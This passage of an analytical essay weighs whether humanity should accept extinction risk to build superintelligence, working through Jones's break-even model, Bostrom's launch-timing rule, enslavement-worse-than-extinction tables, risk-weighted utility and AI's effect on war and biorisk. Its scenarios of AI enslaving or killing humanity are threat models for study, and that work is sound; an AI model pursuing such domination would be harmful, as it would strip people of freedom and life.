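The usual explanation is that each extra dollar adds less to a person's life than the one before. An extra $1,000 helps someone who can't afford a doctor far more than it helps a millionaire. Jones (2025) told business leaders in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone. People who already live well need more years to enjoy what they have.

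Jones had worked out what this means for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He imagines a planner who decides once, on everyone's behalf, whether to adopt advanced AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year, as it has in the United States for 150 years. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but everyone first faces a one-time probability δ of extinction. If U is the total welfare of a world that survives and extinction counts as zero, the planner should adopt AI when

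(1 − δ) × U(AI) > U(no AI).

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI).

This cutoff is the break-even risk written in different symbols. The loss is all the welfare people would have had without AI, and the gain is whatever welfare AI adds.

How much AI adds depends on γ, the number for risk aversion. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to her if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones sets the value of life from what people will pay for safety. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is then

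7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year at today's level is worth 6. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Death costs 6 for each year lost, and unlimited riches add at most 1.

Jones adds up these values over all future years, giving later years less weight and allowing for births and deaths. For γ = 2, the total is 325 without AI and about 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table gives his cutoffs for other cases, including "singularities", in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

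| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 and no gains in health, the loss is almost twenty times the gain. Someone who thought the odds were even should then strongly oppose building AI. Even a 5% risk, the median probability that AI researchers gave in 2023 to an extremely bad outcome, would be slightly too high to justify building it.

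### How much depends on γ

The results change so much between γ = 1 and γ = 2 that an optimist can fairly ask which value is right. Jones points out that most economists who study such questions use values of 1 or more. He also finds it unappealing that, with γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

He also describes a simpler model in which people choose how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. With γ at 1, they should run it for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start, even with γ at 1.

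Assumptions about the value of life matter too. Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% is far below any of Jones's cutoffs, mainly because they assume that people already consume a much larger multiple of the level at which life has no value. In Jones's model, with γ at 2, average Americans consume only seven times that level, so extra consumption adds more to the value of their lives.

The same formula gives a different result for poor people. A year of life is worth 3 to someone who consumes a quarter of the American average, so unlimited wealth would add 4. The gain is then larger than the loss, and Jones expects people on low incomes to be more willing to gamble on AI. But this person would get 3 of those 4 points by reaching today's American average, which ordinary growth or help from richer countries could achieve without any risk of extinction.

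A more basic reply to Jones is that AI might bring things unlike extra consumption, such as lasting peace or new kinds of friendship and art. The low value of a third iPhone is a poor guide to what those would be worth. The ceiling of 7 comes from a formula for consumption, and everything that makes life good may not have such a ceiling.

### Longer lives

Jones identifies longer life as a benefit that isn't subject to diminishing returns. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double to 200 years. With 10% growth, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

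Lower mortality has this effect because, in Jones's phrase, it is "in the same units" as existential risk. In his model, a second century of life doesn't lose value just because it comes second, the way a second car does. If a woman's yearly risk of dying from disease falls by half a percentage point and her yearly risk of dying because of AI rises by the same amount, she is as likely to survive as before. In his 2025 talk, Jones said that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a model around life expectancy.

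Jones treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He acknowledges that many people think the second is worse, and that the cutoffs would be lower if they are right.

The large cutoffs also depend on people having no other way to get the cures. If narrow tools like the one in the Swedish breast cancer trial could lower the death rate to 0.75% on their own, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 29% to about 18%.

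### Giving the future more weight

Jones finds that giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the highest extinction risk worth accepting, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In his example, AI delivers infinite consumption and γ is 2. If AI does nothing for health, giving the future more weight lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. Ordinary growth would make people very rich within a few centuries anyway, so AI only makes them rich sooner, while extinction would prevent all later generations from living. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too.

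The 91.2% depends heavily on the numbers Jones picked for this example. Each year counts for 0.55% less than the one before at the higher death rate, but only 0.05% less at the lower rate, so the world with AI has, in effect, a future eleven times as long. He also keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever.

To check whether this growth was responsible, he considered a world in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who gave all generations equal weight would then accept a risk of up to 50%. At even odds the planner would be neutral, because the gain would be as large as the loss.

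### Outcomes worse than extinction

Jones gives the catastrophe a value of zero, which suits extinction. Enslavement might be worth less than zero, or worse than not existing. Suppose present life is worth 100 and a good future with AI would be worth 200. The gain is 100 in either case, but the break-even risk depends on which catastrophe people have in mind.

| Catastrophe | Value | Loss | Break-even risk |
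|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable captivity | 50 | 50 | 2/3 |
| Extinction | 0 | 100 | 1/2 |
| Enslavement | −100 | 200 | 1/3 |
| Enslavement with extreme suffering | −800 | 900 | 1/10 |

In Jones's model, a catastrophe as bad as ordinary life is good would lower the cutoff of 4.9% to about 2.5%.

Considering enslavement instead of extinction as the catastrophe doesn't always strengthen the case for caution. Captives might prefer living to dying if machines fed and entertained them, and then extinction would be the worse outcome. But someone who says that AI "could enslave us" usually imagines something much grimmer, and the grimmer it is, the higher the odds of a good outcome must be to offset it.

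The worst futures may be bad to a greater degree than the best are good. Few people would accept an hour of the worst possible pain for an hour of the greatest possible pleasure. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, notes that some people think the range of misery we can experience is wider than the range of fulfilment. This may be true, but agony may also just be easier to imagine than bliss, just as Tyler Cowen thinks destruction is easier to imagine than progress.

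Suffering-focused views, which give special priority to preventing suffering, offer another reason. According to one such view, the Asymmetry, it is bad to create a miserable person but not good in itself to create a happy one. If AI led to a vast new population, those people's misery would then count in full, but their happiness would not make the outcome any better.

The philosopher William MacAskill rejects the Asymmetry. He thinks any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering supports equally well the claim that it is good to create a flourishing one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* replies that this is much too strong, since many arguments that miserable lives are bad don't support the view that happy lives are good. For example, a miserable person has a complaint about her life, but nobody exists to complain when a happy person is never born.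 This is a fair objection to MacAskill's sweeping claim, but it doesn't show that happy lives add no value.

Some people go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Critics object that this view seems to make preventing the tiniest chance of one tortured life more important than guaranteeing a trillion blissful ones. Its defenders answer that tiny probabilities are a separate problem, and that we should first compare the two outcomes as if both were certain. Even if the defenders are right, it doesn't follow that nobody should build AI. Extreme suffering already exists, so they would need to know whether building AI or not building it leads to more.

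There are also arguments that the best futures would be better than the worst would be bad. In the same paper, Pettigrew considers the idea that great art and science are valuable beyond the pleasure they give. If so, a flourishing world would contain a great deal of this extra value, and a miserable world might contain nothing equally bad.

MacAskill has argued that the worst possible world would be much worse than the best would be good, but that the best is more likely. More recently, in Forethought's *Better Futures*, he has put the chance of surviving this century above 80% while expecting a future less than 10% as good as the best that is feasible. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* supports this expectation by arguing that a near-best future is a very narrow target, which society is unlikely to hit unless some people try hard to work out what is best. A future that falls far short of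 the best could still be much better than the present, but anyone who pictures the good outcome of AI as close to perfect is probably exaggerating the gain.

### Is peace the opposite of enslavement?

Enslavement and peace, the two outcomes in the symmetry argument, could happen together. The opposite of enslavement is freedom, not peace, and a population of slaves can live in peace if its master is strong enough to stop any fighting.

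The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that they would, because even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. He uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) illustrates with a horse. A rider may let the horse wander wherever it likes, but the horse isn't free, since the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. In Pettit's terms, the rider dominates the horse because the rider has the power to interfere in its choices and the horse can't control that power, even if the rider never uses it.

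Sparrow argues that a machine that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He thinks people would not be free even if it asked them what they wanted and listened to the answer. Governments do this too, but their citizens are free only because they could remove the government, and people could not remove a superintelligence. Pettit says that citizens of a free society can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people would behave towards a superintelligence more like pets eager to please their owner.

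Not everyone minds this prospect. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying people will want to be "the family pet". But if Sparrow is right, the good outcome is worth less than it seems. Suppose peace and plenty under AI would be worth 200, but the loss of freedom takes away 60. The good outcome is then worth 140, which is 40 more than present life. If enslavement is worth −100, the break-even risk falls from one third to one sixth.

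If the loss of freedom took away more than 100, no risk would be worth taking. Luck compares this to boarding a plane. Most people accept a small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrifying days, they would stay at home however small the chance of a crash.

Luck doesn't think domination has to be bad, however. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God, who would have even more power over people than a superintelligence, yet many people who value freedom would be glad if God existed. He also imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. Luck thinks the future is clearly better if an AI can overrule people and stops the slaughter than if it can never act against their wishes and lets them go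 ahead. Parents also dominate their children, and children are better off for it. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, provided something could still stop them for the right reasons.

His example shows that being overruled can be better than being free to do something monstrous, but it gives less reason to accept a permanent master in ordinary times. Children grow up, and other adults can step in if a parent is cruel. Luck grants that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

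Other writers judge a future more by how well people live in it than by who holds power. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* suggests that people could thrive in a world increasingly dominated by AI because they would benefit from its wealth and technology. Someone who lives under a brutal government she can't remove would be better off under a kinder AI, even if she couldn't remove it either.

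Peace may not require a master. Machines that people control could help countries check that their rivals are keeping to a treaty, and Sparrow's objection wouldn't apply to those machines. But in the symmetry argument, peace comes from a machine so powerful that it could also enslave everyone. The more the peace depends on that power, the closer it comes to the outcome Sparrow fears.

### Loss aversion and attitudes to risk

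Diminishing returns concern how much outcomes are worth. They are easy to confuse with loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Many people refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, even if they are so well off that neither sum would change how they live. Diminishing returns can't explain this, because an extra dollar is worth almost the same to someone that well off whether they win or lose.

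Whether something feels like a loss also depends on what people are used to. Moving into a medium-sized house feels like a loss to a family used to a large one and a gain to a family used to a small flat. Loss aversion therefore has more to do with how people react to a change than with how good the result is. Jones's argument doesn't rely on loss aversion, because his planner compares only the total welfare in each outcome. So an optimist can't answer Jones by saying that people who worry about AI are merely loss-averse, though some of them may be.

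A third idea is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a person to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. To maximize expected value, she should choose the second reserve, where she would see 50 on average. Yet it seems reasonable for her to choose the first and be sure of a good day.

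Her hundredth bird is worth as much to her as her first, so diminishing returns don't explain the choice. On Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is

worst + R(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the best outcome and R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) is simply p, this is expected value. If R(p) is p^1.5, an even chance gets a weight of only 0.35, and the second reserve is worth about 35 birds to her.

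This attitude would lead a person to reject even odds on AI where ordinary expected value would leave them neutral. If present life is worth 100, a good future 200 and extinction 0, an even chance of the good future or extinction is worth only about 71 to someone with this attitude, and the break-even risk of extinction falls from 50% to 37%. If the catastrophe is instead enslavement, valued at −100, the break-even risk falls from 33% to 24%.

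One objection is that people who choose this way can end up worse off for certain. Suppose Sheila plans a second trip and must choose between a reserve that again guarantees 49 new species and one that offers 100 only if the migration has started. If she chooses the guarantee both times, she sees 98 new species. If she gambles both times, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both trips in advance, she can treat them as a single choice and take both gambles. This is a good answer for Sheila, and the objection is even weaker against caution about AI, because no second gamble can make up for the first if the first ends in extinction.

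Buchak's theory covers only one kind of caution. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes this kind from a reluctance to act when the probabilities are unknown, and from a dislike of actions that might achieve nothing or do harm. Someone who opposes building AI because the probabilities are unknown therefore needs a different theory to defend that position.

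### When caution favours extinction

Buchak's theory also has a disturbing implication for anyone who uses it to argue for caution about AI. Pettigrew assigns a value of 10¹⁹ to a billion-year future in which almost everyone is extremely happy, and −10¹⁹ to one in which almost everyone suffers terribly, perhaps enslaved to a small oligarchy. Extinction within a century and a mediocre future are both worth almost nothing by comparison. He puts the chance of the happy future at 1 in 100,000 and makes the miserable one a hundred times less likely.

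A donation that slightly lowers the risk of extinction makes both long futures slightly more likely, in proportion to their existing chances. By expected value, the donation is well worth making, because the happy future gets a hundred times more of the extra probability than the miserable one. But if a person has a moderate attitude to risk, represented by R(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million and the miserable one about 1 in 7 million, so the miserable future matters more. She should therefore give her money to an imaginary charity that works for a painless end to humanity.

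Pettigrew says he is agnostic about this conclusion, and he expects many readers to take it as proof that something is wrong with the view of value behind it. If the conclusion holds, giving extra weight to the worst AI outcomes needn't favour human survival. When extinction is assigned zero value and AI might enslave people for a billion years, extinction can seem safer than survival.

Pettigrew then argues that even people who are comfortable with risk might have to accept the conclusion. In his example, eight hikers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain, and their leader has to decide for all of them whether to go on. Five would take the risk and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that a person who chooses for others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Most people are fairly cautious, and a choice about extinction affects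 everyone.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think the leader should turn back for a simpler reason: she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is. Their explanation also applies to AI, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm have never agreed to the gamble.

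Respecting the risk attitudes of people who don't exist yet is even harder. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that our choices affect who will be born and how cautious those people will be, so a choice can change the attitudes that were supposed to guide it. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, adds that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both works when the population can vary and respects those attitudes when the population is fixed.

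Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also deny that a very cautious person should hasten extinction. Few people would give up having children, so anyone who wanted to end humanity would probably have to use violent means such as war or engineered diseases, which could make a long and miserable future more likely. Whatever one's attitude to risk, turning a miserable future into a happy or mediocre one would also be better than replacing it with extinction. By this reasoning, a person who fears enslavement by AI most should work to prevent it, for instance by making sure that no small group can control the most powerful machines.

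## The deaths and dangers that AI might prevent

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that refusing to gamble on AI would not keep humanity safe. He answers the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by replying that they will die without it too. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and old age. He thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

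Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. She may die on the operating table, but without the operation she has perhaps a few months, and a small daily risk of death that adds up. Whether and when she should have the operation depends on how skilled the surgeon is, whether a better one will be available soon, and how much longer and better she would live if it worked. Some of the writers he is answering instead compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play goes home unharmed.

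Bostrom thinks that, for people alive today, the good outcome is worth a large risk of the bad one, so someone who accepts this comparison isn't neutral about AI.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and at that rate a person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

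(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This is the break-even risk again, with a loss of 40 years and a gain of 1,360.

If success gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be one third. If those years were also twice as good as the years people have now, the limit would be two thirds. Even one third is far above the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. As in Jones's model, the longer lives make such large risks look worth taking.

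The 97% figure has drawn the most criticism. The model shows only that, given its assumptions, life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%. Answering a critic online, Bostrom wrote that the model is not meant to show that a risk of up to 97% is acceptable, and that saying so could be highly misleading. It leaves out, for example, how the gains and losses fall on different people, and that most people value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future.

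### When to operate

A patient may do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long humanity should wait. Each year of safety research makes a launch less dangerous, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research shrinks the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to a rule: launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe is no higher than

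(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.051 and the threshold is 32%.

If the risk is 50%, a year of research lowers it to 47.5%, so the chance of success rises from 50% to 52.5%. That makes success 5% more likely, which outweighs the loss of the 2.5% of people who die that year. If the risk is 30%, a year of research raises the chance of success from 70% to 71.5%. That makes success only about 2% more likely, which is too little to outweigh the deaths.

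The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 0.6 years |
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

The longest waits come when the risk starts very high and research is slow but still useful, because fast research soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow research makes it achieve too little. On this model, someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects research to remove only 1% of it a year should launch today.

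Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate gives people the right average of 40 more years of life, but it has too many of them dying early. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's people. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 1% is a reasonable rough estimate for the next two decades. At that rate, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about 23 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch is 15% instead of 32%.

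Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before, the later centuries of a very long life are worth little. In the same example (with his original death rate), the wait then rises from 9 years to 15. But if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, these people want it sooner, and the wait falls to about 6 years.

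The highest acceptable risk falls if each added year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom sets risk aversion (γ) for years of life at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, so a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good. In the simple model, this would lower the limit from 97% to 93%, or from 33% to 26% if success gave people only 60 years.

### Fast, then slow

Bostrom bases these waiting times on the assumptions that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety research advances at a steady pace. In a fuller model, he supposes that the research speeds up once a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown.

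On these assumptions, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases, developers should even speed up to reach the productive period sooner. He also models safety tests, which let developers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

Nobody has measured the burst of progress that this plan depends on. Researchers can learn more from a real system than from a theory about one, but they may still not understand it. OpenAI had full access to GPT-6 Astra and still couldn't find the exact cause of the model's poor work on safety tasks.

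The plan also needs someone who can stop. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any lead is only a few months. A government or international ban could last longer, but he lists many ways it could go wrong. For example, work might move into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and several would also apply to his short pause if governments had to enforce it.

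### Objections to the surgery comparison

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon gets from the patient before operating. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's people to consent first. He doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He doubts that a majority would agree, and expects that the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000.

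Requiring a majority is hard on people who can't wait. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, and a healthy majority could vote for a delay that a 75-year-old with cancer won't survive. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many people think society should, also favours an earlier date. But a patient who is willing to risk an operation may accept that risk only for herself, while an early launch of AI would also put everyone else at risk.

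Critics on the forum LessWrong raised a related problem. In a footnote, Bostrom lets readers interpret the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic pointed out that the simple model, like Jones's, then gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people, as long as any survivors live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the first is worse, because the second is certain to leave survivors who can have children.

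Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. Both points help explain why the second deal seems so horrible, but not why a person who cares about later generations should accept the first.

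Other critics suggested different ways to extend life, such as research on ageing, narrower AI tools, or preserving people's brains until doctors can revive them. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, and he models a sharp fall in the death rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is without superintelligence, and his case for haste depends heavily on that likelihood. Life expectancy at birth already differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, so for many people ordinary medicine and money could provide much of the 20-year gain in his more modest example.

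The simple model also assumes that the worst AI can do is kill everyone. Several critics feared that powerful people or machines would keep the rest of humanity in servitude, and here the very medicine that makes success so attractive would make failure worse. Suppose that captives also live for 1,400 years and that each year is as bad as a year of ordinary life is good. If x is now the probability of enslavement, launching is better than never launching only when

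(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40,

so the limit falls from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom's result therefore depends on the catastrophe being a quick death. If it is a long captivity, his model requires a good outcome to be slightly more likely than a bad one.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making his argument easy to back away from. He says readers will remember the comparison of superintelligence to surgery for a fatal disease, and if they object, Bostrom can say he was just working out what follows if only people alive today matter. Philosophers often explore views they don't fully accept, and Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But the complaint is partly fair, because he presents the surgery comparison as the appropriate one, and it is much less apt for anyone who also cares about people not yet born.

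### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's model uses a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including those whose existence depends on our choices. Bostrom also wrote one of the best-known papers on what the impersonal view implies.

Bostrom (2003) concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of all the lives that could ever exist, whereas extinction would lose all of them. He reached this conclusion even though the losses from delay are large in absolute terms. The cluster of galaxies around our own has about ten trillion stars, and if each could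 support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

The two papers are consistent. In 2003 he already wrote that people with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrived.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, would wait until the existential risk from AI is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. They reject the comparison with a new drug, because a drug's side effects harm only some people, whereas extinction would affect everyone. They also argue that humanity could lose the cosmos through extinction, in answer to some enthusiasts who say it loses a galaxy with every year of delay.

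Bostrom's launch rule can show how much depends on the choice of view. Applying it to the impersonal view means replacing each person's risk of death with humanity's risk of extinction. This example assumes that dangers other than AI carry a 1% risk of extinction per century and that a successful superintelligence would remove that risk. As before, the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The second row follows a forum critic's suggestion that people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations.

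| What people care about | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The life expectancy of people alive today | 9 years | 32% |
| The same, but they give up a tenth of it for later generations | 22 years | 16% |
| Humanity's survival | 108 years | 0.2% |
| Reaching a risk of 0.001% before launch | 211 years | 0.001% |

The longer waits are only illustrations, because nobody can count on research to remove 5% of the risk every year for a century. But the best waiting time ranges from nine years to more than a century even though the facts are the same in every row. People who agree about what AI might do can therefore still disagree about whether to hurry.

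On these numbers, the wait in the last row is too long even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. The second century of waiting would reduce the risk from AI by less than 0.2 percentage points, while other dangers would add about one point. Waiting that long would make sense only if those dangers were much smaller, or if superintelligence would do little to reduce them.

Philosophers haven't settled which view is right. Person-affecting views seem to permit creating someone with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, since neither person, if created, could complain that they would otherwise have been better off. Elliott Thornley notes in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to such views. More philosophers now accept this implication, and others have devised person-affecting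 views that avoid it, though Thornley uses the same problem to raise a new objection.

One can doubt the nine-year wait without resolving this dispute. Most people care whether humanity continues after them, even if they care more about their own families. In the second row, a modest sacrifice for later generations more than doubles the wait and halves the risk.

### Would AI bring peace?

Bostrom's case for superintelligence depends mainly on longer lives, while the symmetry argument depends on the prospect of peace. Peace would be very valuable on either view, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people and might end humanity. Bostrom hopes superintelligence would help countries avoid war and defend them against new biological weapons.

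In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is very optimistic about what AI could do for health, but he sees no strong reason to believe that it will favour peace in the same way. In a war, unlike in the fight against disease, both sides can use AI. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies will gain a clear lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. This might produce a stable peace, but only if rival countries accept being overtaken.

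*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers how AI that matches or surpasses the best human experts would affect relations between countries, and identifies several ways it could make war less likely. Rapid growth could leave countries with less to fight over, and AI could help them check that others are obeying arms treaties. It might also judge a crisis more calmly than frightened leaders do, or let governments make promises they can't break.

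The same abilities could also make war more likely. AI that can monitor military sites could verify compliance with a treaty, but it might also find the submarines and mobile missiles that a country relies on to deter a nuclear attack. AI that makes fast decisions would leave leaders less time to stop a crisis from escalating. Countries can't count an opponent's AI capabilities as they count its missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war.

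Rendall and colleagues are especially concerned about preventive attacks. States have gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and superintelligence might give one very suddenly. Leaders may, however, dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over research that looks harmless. But a government might take that risk if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Overall, Rendall and colleagues find the effect of such AI on international relations very hard to predict.

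AI could also make it harder to contain smaller wars. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), great powers have often been able to restrain the allies who fight on their behalf, or to deny responsibility for what those allies do. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions make both harder, and fake videos could make it harder for governments to trust the information they get in a crisis.

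There are few numerical estimates of any of this. *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most mental work. By late 2025, 34 forecasters had put the probability that deterrence would no longer hold at 30%. That is a small group, and the end of deterrence might lead to war, to domination by one country, or to a peace in which nuclear weapons no longer matter.

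The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a rough upper limit on how much AI could help. If progress is rapid, its median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 15% and attributed 10 of those percentage points to AI. AI would therefore add more danger than it removed even if it eliminated the other 5 points. However, the forecast may already include some protection by AI, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous the century would be without AI.

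The dangers would probably also arrive before the benefits. The most impressive ways AI might keep the peace require a superintelligence that people can trust, but countries can race to build one, or fight over it, long before it exists. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time such systems become possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short, but it is equally a reason to doubt that racing to build superintelligence would make the world more peaceful in the meantime.

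Forecasters have studied pandemics in more detail. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those yearly risks amount to 3% and 14%.

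*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, reports that AI had already reached some of these abilities, which the forecasters hadn't expected before 2030. Later evidence was a little more reassuring. In mid-2025, the company Active Site ran a randomised trial to test how much access to language models improves people's skills in a biology laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. But the models in that trial were much weaker than those of late 2026.

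An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill fewer than die on an ordinary day, so the extra risk hardly affects a calculation like Bostrom's unless some epidemics are far larger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an engineered disease could be that large, since it might spread around the world before anyone could defend against it. A superintelligence might eventually provide a defence, but some protection is available much sooner. The experts in the biosecurity study thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, would bring the risk back close to its original level.

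## Harms that cannot be undone and the value of waiting

If the good and bad outcomes of advanced AI balance exactly, someone who goes by expected value is neutral between building it now and never building it. But she can also wait and find out more. Even then, this option matters because a society that waits can still build AI later, but it can't undo building AI if it ends up enslaved.

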